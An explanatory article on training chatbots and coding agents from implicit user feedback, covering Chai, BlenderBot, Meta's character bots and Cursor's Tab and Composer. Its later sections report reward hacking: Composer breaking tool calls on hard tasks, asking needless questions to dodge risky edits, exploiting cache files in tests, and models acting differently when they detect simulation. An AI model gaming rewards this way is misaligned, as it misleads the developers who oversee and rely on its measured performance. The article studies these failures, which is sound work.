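Both probabilities also depend on the words already written in the answer. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the chatbot gave "water" a probability of 0.60 before seeing the complaint and 0.03 after. The advantage is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, so training makes the word less likely. If "YES" rises from 0.50 to 0.90, its advantage is +0.59, so training discourages the extra words while making the correct answer more likely.

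After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every test, for example from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on one general benchmark but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding questions. Kara and Ersoy (2026) found in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* that training on a step-by-step critique beat training on a simple right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 points, which is more reason to think that detailed feedback helps. But a language model wrote the critiques, and few users write comments that thorough.

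Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, their method raises the reward that the user privately assigns to the answer. This is attractive if users are good judges, but if a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false and the chatbot accepts the objection, training will push the chatbot towards the user's mistake.

### When the message misleads

Users can be wrong about what they asked for. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reproduces a conversation in which someone asks for "a 2000 word essay" and then complains, "i said 2000 + word". The Meta team sees the complaint as a useful clue to what the user meant. But a system that treats it as proof that the chatbot ignored an instruction will penalise the chatbot for doing what the user asked. A complaint may also be about an earlier answer. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback is about the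 latest one, but acknowledge that this isn't always true.

A user may also be angry about something other than the chatbot's answer. Someone who writes "this is ridiculous" while drafting a reply to a landlord is probably complaining about the landlord. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), a study of dialogue systems that companies use for specific tasks, lists a system's poor performance, usefulness and ease of use among the causes of frustration. Most of these have nothing to do with the wording of a particular answer. The paper also warns that inferring frustration from general satisfaction scores is error-prone.

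Sarcasm is a particular problem for positive labels because there are so few. Suppose 1,000 follow-up messages contain 170 complaints and 10 expressions of praise, matching Peng and colleagues' proportions. If 3% of the complaints are sarcastic, such as "Great, more almonds", and the program takes them literally, it will label 15 messages positive, including 5 complaints. A third of the positive labels would be wrong, although the program misread only 5 of the 1,000 messages.

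People also differ in how openly they complain, which distorts comparisons between groups of users, just as re-roll habits distort comparisons between tasks. If two groups each get 100 bad answers, and one complains about 30 of them while the other complains about 10, training will concentrate on the first group's problems. A detector may even count a polite complaint, such as "Thank you, could you perhaps check it once more?", as praise. There is little evidence on how well the detectors work outside English. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left non-English conversations out of their evaluation because their annotators didn't know the languages, and the Meta team excluded non-English prompts from training.

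### Products that flag angry wording

At least one widely used product looks for frustration in what people type. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code searches users' messages for swear words, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. It uses fixed text patterns, which take very little computation, instead of a language model. These patterns match "this sucks" whether the programmer means the assistant or code inherited from a colleague.

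Neither the leaked code nor the reporting on it shows that the flag feeds training. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, told Scientific American that the flag doesn't change the model's behaviour and is there to show whether users are getting more frustrated from one release to the next. Another developer, quoted in Futurism's *Rage Counter*, said the program silently sends the flag to analytics. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned that companies can start using such a signal for purposes users neither expect nor agree to. Training would be an obvious one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already uses dissatisfied follow-up messages in training.

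## Turning logged behaviour into a reward

Before re-rolls, silences and complaints can train a chatbot, a developer has to turn them into a number for each answer. An early system took the number straight from the user's reply. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 small chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot answers. They gave an answer a higher reward if the user replied cheerfully, typed a lot or laughed, which they detected by counting "ha" in the reply. They also rewarded long conversations, a mood that improved over time, answers close in meaning to the user's message, and questions. The total was a weighted sum (weights rounded here):

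reward = 0.157 × question + 0.153 × laughter + 0.148 × words typed + 0.142 × sentiment + 0.142 × improvement in sentiment + 0.138 × similarity + 0.120 × conversation length

The question reward depends only on the chatbot's own words. An answer got half a point for a word such as "what" or "how" and another half for a question mark. Chatbots trained only to maximise the total reward quickly learned to ask a question in every answer and always use the maximum length of 30 tokens, producing lines like "where did you say to me?" Adding a KL penalty for drifting from the original language model kept their English plausible and made them more polite and cheerful. Paid raters scored each chatbot on five seven-point scales, for a maximum of 35. Versions with the penalty got between 14.0 and 14.7, and versions without it between 10.6 and 11.9. But training did not improve the ratings over those of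 the original model.

The team also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The one trained on users' sentiment scored 15.4 and the one trained on thumbs votes scored 13.0. The team attributed the lower score to users voting too rarely. In a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected about three times as much data and repeated the comparison on a different base model. The gap disappeared, with sentiment scoring 14.4 and votes 14.5, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The best chatbot trained on a combined reward scored 12.2, well below the 16.0 of the chatbot without this training. They suspected that the trained chatbot kept repeating the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. They also compared 30 possible rewards with users' votes, and found that conversations did not last longer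 after upvoted answers than after others.

### From an event to a label

These early chatbots learned from answers that users had already reacted to. Developers score new answers with a reward model trained on logged reactions instead of raters' comparisons.

The first step is to choose an event to predict, such as a reply, a re-roll or a thumbs-up. The second is to decide how long to wait for it. Nie and colleagues wait ten minutes for a reply, while Irvine and colleagues require at least *K* further messages from the user. Each answer then gets a label:

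s = 1 if the event happens within the window, and s = 0 if it does not

The window determines which answers get the credit for a long conversation. Jaques and colleagues spread the credit backwards from the end, halving it with each step. In a conversation with ten answers, the ninth gets 5 points and the fifth gets 0.3. With *K* = 2, the rule used at Chai gives the ninth answer 0 and the fifth answer 1. The two rules rank these answers in opposite order, and neither team can check its rule against the log, because the log doesn't show why the user went on.

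### Training the classifier

The classifier is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, *u*. It reads the conversation *x* up to and including the answer *y*, but nothing after that. The user's reaction enters only through the label, since the classifier will later have to score answers that have no reaction yet. The function σ turns *u* into a probability *p*, and training lowers the binary cross-entropy:

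p = σ( u(x, y) )

loss = −[ s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p) ]

If the classifier predicts a 90% chance of a reply and the user replies, the loss is 0.11. If the user leaves, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Over many examples, the classifier minimises its loss by predicting how often users actually reply. If 70% of users reply to a certain kind of answer, the best prediction for it is 0.7.

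This is why developers can use labels that are often wrong about individual answers. In the earlier invented example, users re-rolled 44% of bad answers and 12% of good ones. A classifier that could tell good answers from bad ones would learn to give good answers an 88% chance of being kept and bad ones 56%. It would rank them correctly, and more data would make its estimates more precise. Irvine and colleagues' results at Chai fit this. They trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million answers, and each tenfold increase in data raised the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in reward model size.

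More data doesn't help when users' behaviour depends on something other than an answer's quality. If users re-roll playful answers more often than plain ones just to see another, the classifier will score playful answers lower than equally good plain ones, and more data will only make it more confident in those scores.

### Combining several scores

A single event captures only part of what the developer cares about, so developers often train one classifier per event and add up the results. Many also include a preference model trained on paid raters' comparisons:

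R(x, y) = w₀ · r(x, y) + w₁ · p₁(x, y) + … + wₙ · pₙ(x, y)

Here *r* is the preference model's score, each *p* is one classifier's prediction, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. Events the developer wants to avoid, such as re-rolls, get negative weights. The scores also need a common scale. Otherwise, if the chance of a reply ranges from 50% to 95% while the chance of a heart emoji stays close to 0.1%, the heart emoji would barely affect the sum. A common fix is to subtract each score's average and divide by its standard deviation.

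Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to Petra's request for dinners without nuts. One lists five safe dinners. The other lists four and promises to reveal a "secret fifth dish" if she asks. With invented scores on a common scale, the result depends on the weights:

| | Preference score | Reply | Re-roll | Total, weights 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 | Total, weights 0.7, 0.1, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
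| Five dinners | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Four dinners and a secret | −0.2 | +1.4 | −0.1 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The first set of weights favours the teaser and the second favours the full list. The log can't be used to tell which set is right. Jaques and colleagues (2020) tried only three sets of weights and chose one by chatting with the resulting chatbots. Nie and colleagues describe a composite reward of this kind at Meta but don't publish its weights.

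Another option is to combine the events before training, labelling an answer 1 only if the user continued the conversation and did not re-roll the answer. This avoids choosing weights, and a high chance of a reply can't make up for a near-certain re-roll as easily as in a sum. But the joint label can be harsh. With *K* = 2, all three answers in Petra's conversation get 0, including the nut-free list, because she sent fewer than two messages after each one.

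### Using the score

Best-of-N shows the user the answer with the highest combined score:

y* = the answer among y₁, …, y_N with the highest R(x, y)

Reinforcement learning raises the average score minus the KL penalty:

average of R(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(policy, reference model)

where β sets how strongly the penalty counts. Jaques and colleagues halved the reward and subtracted the full KL divergence, which amounts to β = 2.

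Best-of-*N* can only pick answers that the chatbot already writes, and it has to generate *N* answers for every message. Reinforcement learning needs no extra computation once training is over, but it can make rare kinds of answer common. Best-of-*N* is therefore a natural way to try out a new reward, and Irvine and colleagues describe it as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

### Chai: conversation endings and re-rolls

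Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the company had fine-tuned on novels. Its reward models were versions of the much smaller GPT-2, the smallest of which had 124 million parameters.

Irvine and colleagues first ran short A/B tests, usually lasting twelve hours, that compared average conversation length with and without a reward model. With 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on conversation endings increased length by 51%, and one trained on re-rolls by 21%. Models trained on star ratings helped less. One that predicted whether an answer would get at least three of the four stars added 10%, while one that predicted the full four stars added about 1%. The team concluded that avoiding poor answers matters more than finding the best ones. Generating 16 answers per message instead of the usual 4 increased length by a further 14%, but quadrupled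 the computation needed to write them.

Conversation endings thus looked like the better label, but a longer test changed the picture. In groups of about 10,000 new users, Irvine and colleagues measured retention on day 30. They compared three reward models, each a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, with no reward model at all:

| Event the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Re-roll rate | Retention on day 30 |
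|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not re-roll the answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users normally stayed for 30 days, a 30.3% gain would mean about 130 did. The model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so conversation length is a poor guide to whether people come back. The advantage of the joint label over re-rolls alone is less certain, because each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

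The reward model also worked on a chatbot that Chai had not fine-tuned, a version of GPT-J called Pygmalion. Without a reward model, Pygmalion's conversations were 16% longer than those of Chai's own chatbot, and with one they were 54% longer. This suggests that the reward model had learned something general about what keeps users talking.

Irvine and colleagues mainly measured conversation length, re-rolls and retention, and they equate longer conversations and returning users with enjoyment. But retention rises whether users come back because the chatbot is good company or because it has become hard to give up. The results suggest that the method worked well for increasing use, but they are weaker evidence that it benefited users.

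### BlenderBot: what the user writes next

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used logs from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. The logs contained 3.1 million chatbot messages from August 2022 to January 2023. The researchers tried several labels based on the user's next message, including whether there was one, whether it had at least 20 words, and whether it sounded positive or joyful. They used existing language tools to classify the mood, and the mood labels also required at least five words so that very short replies wouldn't count as happy.

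For each label, they trained a classifier with 355 million parameters. BlenderBot wrote 20 answers to a message, and the classifier chose one. Crowdworkers compared up to 200 of these answers with BlenderBot's usual ones, with five workers judging each pair. GPT-3.5 then checked 200 answers for undesirable traits, and on these questions it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. The lead in this table is the share of comparisons that the new answer won minus the share that it lost:

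| Event the classifier predicts | Lead over usual answers | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual answers) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply is positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Reply is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The simplest label, whether the user replied, did worst. Choosing answers that users were likely to reply to raised the average predicted chance of a reply from 0.957 to 0.999, but the crowdworkers liked these answers no better than the usual ones. The chosen answers were also more often controversial, perhaps because provoking people gets them to respond. BlenderBot's weights had not changed, so the controversial answers were already among its 20 candidates and the classifier picked them more often.

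Optimising for long user replies gave the biggest lead with the crowdworkers, but it also made unfriendly answers more common. Pang and colleagues point out that a long message can be a tirade against the chatbot. Predicting joy in the user's reply halved the share of controversial answers and still gave a clear lead.

Of 200 answers, 49 were controversial when the classifier predicted replies, compared with 34 normally, and 25 were unfriendly, compared with 18. The direction is plausible, but the samples are small and the exact rates could easily differ in a larger test. Fewer controversial answers may not always be good. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot trained this way might avoid serious subjects such as injustice or a user's bad news.

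They also tried labels based on the number of messages or words the user would write in the rest of the conversation. They dropped both because the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time on a test where guessing would get 50%. One answer is usually a weak predictor of how the rest of a conversation will go, which makes it hard to reward answers for effects that appear later.

### Meta: two signals, used only for selection

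For its character chatbots, Meta kept annotators' preferences as the main reward partly because Nie and colleagues could control that data. For example, they removed pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model would not mistake long or decorated answers for good ones. They tested classifiers for five user signals:

| Signal | What the user does | What Meta took it to mean |
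|---|---|---|
| p(continue) | Writes again within ten minutes | The answer was engaging and satisfactory |
| p(love) | Reacts with a "love" emoji | The answer was excellent and struck an emotional chord |
| p(thumb up) | Reacts with a thumbs-up | The answer was helpful or accurate |
| p(thumb down) | Reacts with a thumbs-down | The answer was poor, inaccurate or unhelpful |
| p(feedback) | Writes explicit feedback on the answer | The answer needs improvement |

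Of the five signals in the table, only p(continue) is implicit feedback, since users give the other four on purpose. The table has no signal for re-rolls, although training on re-rolls improved retention at Chai more than training on continued conversations did.

The team kept p(continue) and p(thumb up), which it found the most consistent and reliable. In a small study, both closely followed the preference model's scores and rose from one version of the chatbot to the next. But the more closely the signals match the annotators' judgements, the less new information they add. The A/B tests that Nie and colleagues describe compare whole model versions or other design choices, so they don't show how much the two signals contributed.

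Nie and colleagues use the two signals only to choose training examples, through rejection sampling. A model writes several answers to a message from recent conversations, and the reward models score them. If the best answer scores above a set threshold, it joins the examples that the next version learns to imitate. The team decided against using the signals directly in reinforcement learning because version 12 of its chatbot had over-optimised a learned reward, and because the signals had four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit. The examples below are invented.

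**Thumbs-up ratings come late.** Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but they do give one to the concrete answer that follows. Suppose the chatbot had first asked Petra whether her guest also reacts to peanuts. She would have answered, then given her thumbs-up to the list of dinners. From many such conversations, the classifier learns to score long answers above questions. A chatbot trained on the classifier's scores would guess instead of asking, even when a wrong guess could make the guest ill.

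Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are being nice to each other. For example, someone who has enjoyed an hour with a fictional pirate writes "thank you, good night", and the pirate answers, "You're the finest sailor I've ever met. Sleep well!" The user gives a thumbs-up for the whole conversation, but the classifier attributes it to the compliment. Nie and colleagues say that this reproduces the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

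**The proportion of positive labels varies by task.** Suppose 90% of the labels in romantic role-play are positive, compared with 50% in image generation. A classifier could give every romantic answer 0.9 and every image answer 0.5, regardless of quality. If both tasks were equally common, its best guesses would be right 70% of the time. It would look useful in testing, but it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones within either task.

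**The classifiers gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages** and too little to the latest answer. After Petra's angry message about the almond korma, such a classifier would predict that she was dissatisfied and score the nut-free list low, although it was the only good answer she got. If her previous message had been "haha, you're the best", even the walnut pesto might have scored well.

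Nie and colleagues report these biases as observations and don't say how large they are. They explain why using the signals to choose between answers is safer than using them in reinforcement learning. When a developer compares several answers to the same message, the task and the earlier messages are the same for all of them, so the effects of task proportions and earlier mood largely cancel out. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot might learn to steer image requests towards romance if the classifier then classified them as role-play.

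Selection corrects less of the bias from late thumbs and goodbyes, because that bias raises the scores of some answers to a message more than others. If one candidate asks Petra about peanuts and another guesses, p(thumb up) will still be higher for the guess. If one pirate reply says good night and another adds a compliment, p(thumb up) will be higher for the one with the compliment. The next version of the chatbot is then trained on the selected answers. The preference model can correct this only where the annotators saw the problem and the model's score outweighs the user signals.

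## Training continuously on live users

In each round of training, a model answers users, the product logs their reactions, and a program turns the log into rewards. An optimiser updates the model's weights to raise the reward. The developer tests the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and releases it to users, whose reactions start the next round. Meta released eight versions of its character chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened the loop to a few hours.

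### Cursor Tab: when to make a suggestion

Cursor first ran this loop on Tab, a model that predicts what a programmer will type or change next. The editor shows the prediction, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of reactions to learn from.

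Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, so a good model must also learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar, who examined Copilot's internals in 2022, found a small model that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted Tab itself to hold back, and Jain illustrates how a reward can achieve this:

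- the user accepts the suggestion: +0.75
- the user rejects it: −0.25
- the model shows nothing: 0

If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance that the user accepts, is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show a suggestion only above that point. The developer can set any threshold *t* by making the reward 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Rewards of 0.85 and −0.15 would give a threshold of 15%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

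The update uses a method called policy gradient. It changes the weights in this direction:

average of [ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is what the model did (a particular suggestion or none), *R* is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to *a*. ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make *a* more likely, so positive rewards make an action more common and negative ones make it rarer. Suppose Tab makes the same suggestion in 100 similar places. If users accept it in 10, the rewards add up to 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15, and the update makes the suggestion less likely. If they accept it in 40, the total is +15 and the suggestion becomes more likely.

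The policy gradient formula gives the right direction only with on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current model, so every update makes the existing log slightly out of date. If the old model made a suggestion once in 1,000 cases, the log contains hardly any reactions to it, even if the new model makes it once in ten. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

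### A higher accept rate with fewer suggestions

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. On these figures, programmers got about as much help as before with a lot less distraction, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than a 28% increase in accepted suggestions would be.

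In *Windsurf Tab v2*, Cognition, which owns the rival editor Windsurf, objects to the accept rate as a goal because a model's developer can raise it simply by making fewer predictions. In the extreme case, a model would appear once an hour to suggest something obvious. Cognition kept the frequency of predictions constant and used reinforcement learning and A/B tests to increase the amount of code that users accept. At the same accept rate, its new model wrote an average of 54% more characters per prediction. But the training also made the model try too hard to restore half-typed code to a runnable state.

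Cognition also found that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model not bold enough. It responded by letting users choose how aggressive the model should be. Cursor's 25% threshold, if it used that number, would be a compromise between similar groups of users, those who want frequent help and those who want few interruptions.

Few outsiders can repeat such an experiment, because they lack the users. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt by the team behind RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework. They modified an open-source coding plugin so that it reported a rejection if the user made other edits or didn't press Tab within 10 seconds, which would also count a programmer who spent 11 seconds reading a suggestion as rejecting it. The team had no large group of users, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1,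 scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model in the same family with 32 billion. This is weak evidence that programmers would prefer its suggestions, since the small model may have learned to write what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly rather than what programmers would accept.

### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

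Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Cursor normally trains Composer on simulated coding tasks. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but copying the programmer is much harder. Models that simulate the user help, but they introduce errors that training on real users avoids.

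Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs the new version on test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the new version shows no significant regressions, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for them. The cycle takes about five hours.

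Live training can only improve a model that is already good, because users stop using a bad model and so give no feedback. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, made this point in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Composer 1.5 received 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026).

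Jackson and colleagues then improved Composer 1.5 with live training and report these results from A/B tests:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

The changes are probably relative, as the latency change must be. For example, if users previously sent a dissatisfied message after 10 of every 100 answers, they would now do so after about 9.7. Cursor doesn't publish the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are.

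The first measure is better evidence than Tab's accept rate, because a programmer can accept an edit and delete it a minute later. But it is a proportion, so an agent can raise it by attempting fewer risky edits. Suppose Composer makes 1,000 edits, and users keep 90% of the 800 safe ones and 40% of the 200 risky ones, or 800 edits in total (80%). If Composer replaces half of the risky edits with questions, users keep 760 of 900 edits (84%). The proportion rises even though users keep 40 fewer edits. Latency may fall as well, since asking a question usually takes less time than writing code. Composer did learn to replace edits with questions at one point, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they ran the tests before or after correcting this.

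### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format that Cursor's software carries out. Sometimes a call is invalid and nothing happens. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data, which seems reasonable, since an invalid call is weak evidence of the quality of Composer's code.

Composer learned to write broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, but a simple scheme shows the incentive. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded attempt counts for nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, a genuine attempt earns on average

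p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so a broken call is worth more than trying on any task that Composer is more likely to fail than to complete:

| Chance of success | Genuine attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose that Composer gets 60 tasks with an 80% chance of success and 40 with a 30% chance. If it tries them all, it completes 48 + 12 = 60 tasks and the average reward is 0.20. If it breaks the tool call on the 40 hard ones, it completes only 48, but the average reward rises to 0.36, or to 0.60 if Cursor leaves the discarded examples out of the average.

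Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but the update rule is enough to explain the behaviour. On a hard task, genuine attempts earn negative rewards, so each update makes them less likely. Attempts with broken calls are discarded and have no effect on the update. But the probabilities of everything Composer could write must add up to 1, so broken calls gain some of the probability that genuine attempts lose. To break calls mainly on hard tasks, Composer only needs to pick up some signs that a task is hard.

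Tab's reward is also zero, deliberately, when Tab shows no suggestion. Showing nothing is a good choice when a suggestion is uncertain, because the programmer carries on typing. But a broken call from an agent does nothing for a programmer who has asked it to fix a bug.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. In the scheme above, a genuine attempt earns at least −1 on average, so breaking the call no longer earns a higher reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found this hack.

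### Needless clarifying questions

Composer also learned a second, subtler hack, which was to avoid risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not treat every question as a failure, as it had with the broken calls.

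With a balanced reward, Composer would at some point stop gaining by asking more questions. Jackson and colleagues say this never happened because of a quirk in the reward function, and they warn that without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. They don't describe the quirk, but it could come from a common technique for reducing noise, in which the developer subtracts the average reward from each reward before the update. Suppose Composer makes four kinds of edit, with rewards of +0.8, +0.4, 0 and −0.4, and questions stay out of the calculation. The average is 0.2, so the two worst kinds become rarer and questions replace them. The average of the remaining two is 0.6, so the edits with a reward of +0.4 now count as below average, even though users were mostly happy with them. Those edits become rarer too, until only the safest kind is left.

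Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code and found that its reward function favoured clarifying questions, so it changed the function until the rate of edits stabilised. Meta's thumbs-up signal was biased against such questions.

Both hacks exploited the steps between the user's reaction and the reward, and neither required Composer to deceive the programmer about its code. Jackson and colleagues regard every one of these steps, from data collection to the reward formula, as something a model can learn to exploit, and a live product has many more such steps than a simulation.

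### Why the loop can drift

In a closed loop, each checkpoint produces the data that trains the next one, so small errors can accumulate over many rounds until the model behaves in a way that nobody chose. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say they need large batches of data to make progress. One reason is that each real request gets a single attempt. In the podcast, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Cursor, explained that in a simulation the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the developer can compare the attempts. With a single attempt, it is hard to tell whether a high reward came from a good answer or an easy question.

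Noise also makes it hard to notice when a new checkpoint is slightly worse. Suppose that users send a dissatisfied follow-up after 10% of answers. A standard A/B test needs about 147,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of 3.13% in that rate, and about 144 million to detect a change of 0.1%. A developer who releases a checkpoint every five hours releases about 34 a week. If each were 0.1% worse than the one before, every comparison with the previous version would look fine, but the total loss over the week would be about 3%.

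Stale data is another cause of drift. Cursor keeps its cycle short partly because training on an older model's data makes over-optimisation more likely. Nie and colleagues at Meta tested part of this by training two chatbots from the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning. During training, one replied to recent conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, and the other to conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth and 1.6% higher on engagement breadth. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all during the test, and breadth is the average share of days or other periods in which people used it.

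In both cases the model in training wrote the replies, and only the conversations leading up to them were old. Even so, the difference in depth was more than half the size of the 19.4% gain that Meta's best release achieved. The test measured engagement, so it doesn't show that users were better off.

Reward models also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' preferences up to 23 September 2024. It picked the preferred answer in 61% of live annotation chats from that batch, but in only 50% of those from the 18 October batch, no better than guessing. After the team added the October data, accuracy on the October batch rose to 64%. Ordinary users' reactions may change more slowly than the annotators' comparisons did. But a developer who kept training against the September reward model for a month would have been using a signal that carried almost no information about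 the newest conversations.

In simulation, Cursor generates new attempts while it updates the weights, and accepts that some come from a model a few steps old. Its live training is fully on-policy, using only attempts from the current model, and Cassano said in the podcast that the processors therefore sit idle for long periods. Policy gradient also has to try varied actions to find out which ones work. Dzhulgakov pointed out that a failed attempt wastes only computing time in simulation but gives a real user a bad experience in live training.

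Programmers also learn which requests Composer handles well and stop making the others, so the log gradually contains less evidence of its weaknesses. They may get used to its style and keep code they would once have rewritten. The code they accept becomes part of the codebase and influences later suggestions.

An update can raise the satisfaction rate by driving dissatisfied users away. Suppose that 600 users like an agent that makes large changes by itself and 400 prefer small ones. At first 80% of the first group and 50% of the second are satisfied, or 68% overall. An update raises satisfaction to 82% in the first group and lowers it to 40% in the second, and half of the second group then leaves. Of the remaining 800 users, 572 are satisfied, or 71.5%. The next round of training has fewer complaints from people who want small changes.

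An A/B test that counts everyone assigned to each group would show the loss, because only 572 of the original 1,000 users are still there and satisfied. Meta's measure of depth can miss such a loss because it leaves out people who didn't use the product during the test. Its measure of breadth includes them. Both measures rose in the test of recent and older prompts, so occasional users giving up can't alone explain the gain in depth.

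### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes the cheating. Real users are trying to get something done and will object. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and that each hack shows developers a problem to fix.

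Cursor's experience with simulated tasks supports the first half of the argument. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which Cursor deletes a feature from a program and the model has to write it again. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. The tests that provide the reward don't penalise solutions obtained this way. Cassano also said that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there than with real users, trying tricks to raise the reward.

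The argument that users expose hacks is weaker. Users who got a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but Cursor's filter discarded those examples, so their annoyance never affected the reward. Cursor found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring the rate of editing, and it found the tricks in the simulated tasks by using AI agents to monitor what the model does. In the cases Cursor describes in detail, discovery depended on engineers measuring the right thing, and live users mainly supplied the evidence.

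The argument depends mostly on its condition that the reward captures what users want, and both hacks happened because it didn't. Programmers are a favourable case, since they can test the answers they get. Some users reward bad answers, for instance when a chatbot flatters them, and then training has no complaints to learn from.

### Longer tasks, newer models and other companies

Cursor was still running the loop after it released Composer 2 in March 2026. Cassano described it in the podcast as finding signals that the user was "happy or sad" about an answer and updating the model every few hours. Most of Composer 2's training took place in simulation, though. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's researchers watched for new behaviours during that training and added rewards to correct them. At one point, for example, the model began writing its long chains of reasoning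 in code comments.

The later Composer 2.5 learned from feedback on individual mistakes. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use users' complaints in much the same way, but Cursor writes the hints itself. Cursor's post on Composer 2.5 doesn't discuss live training.

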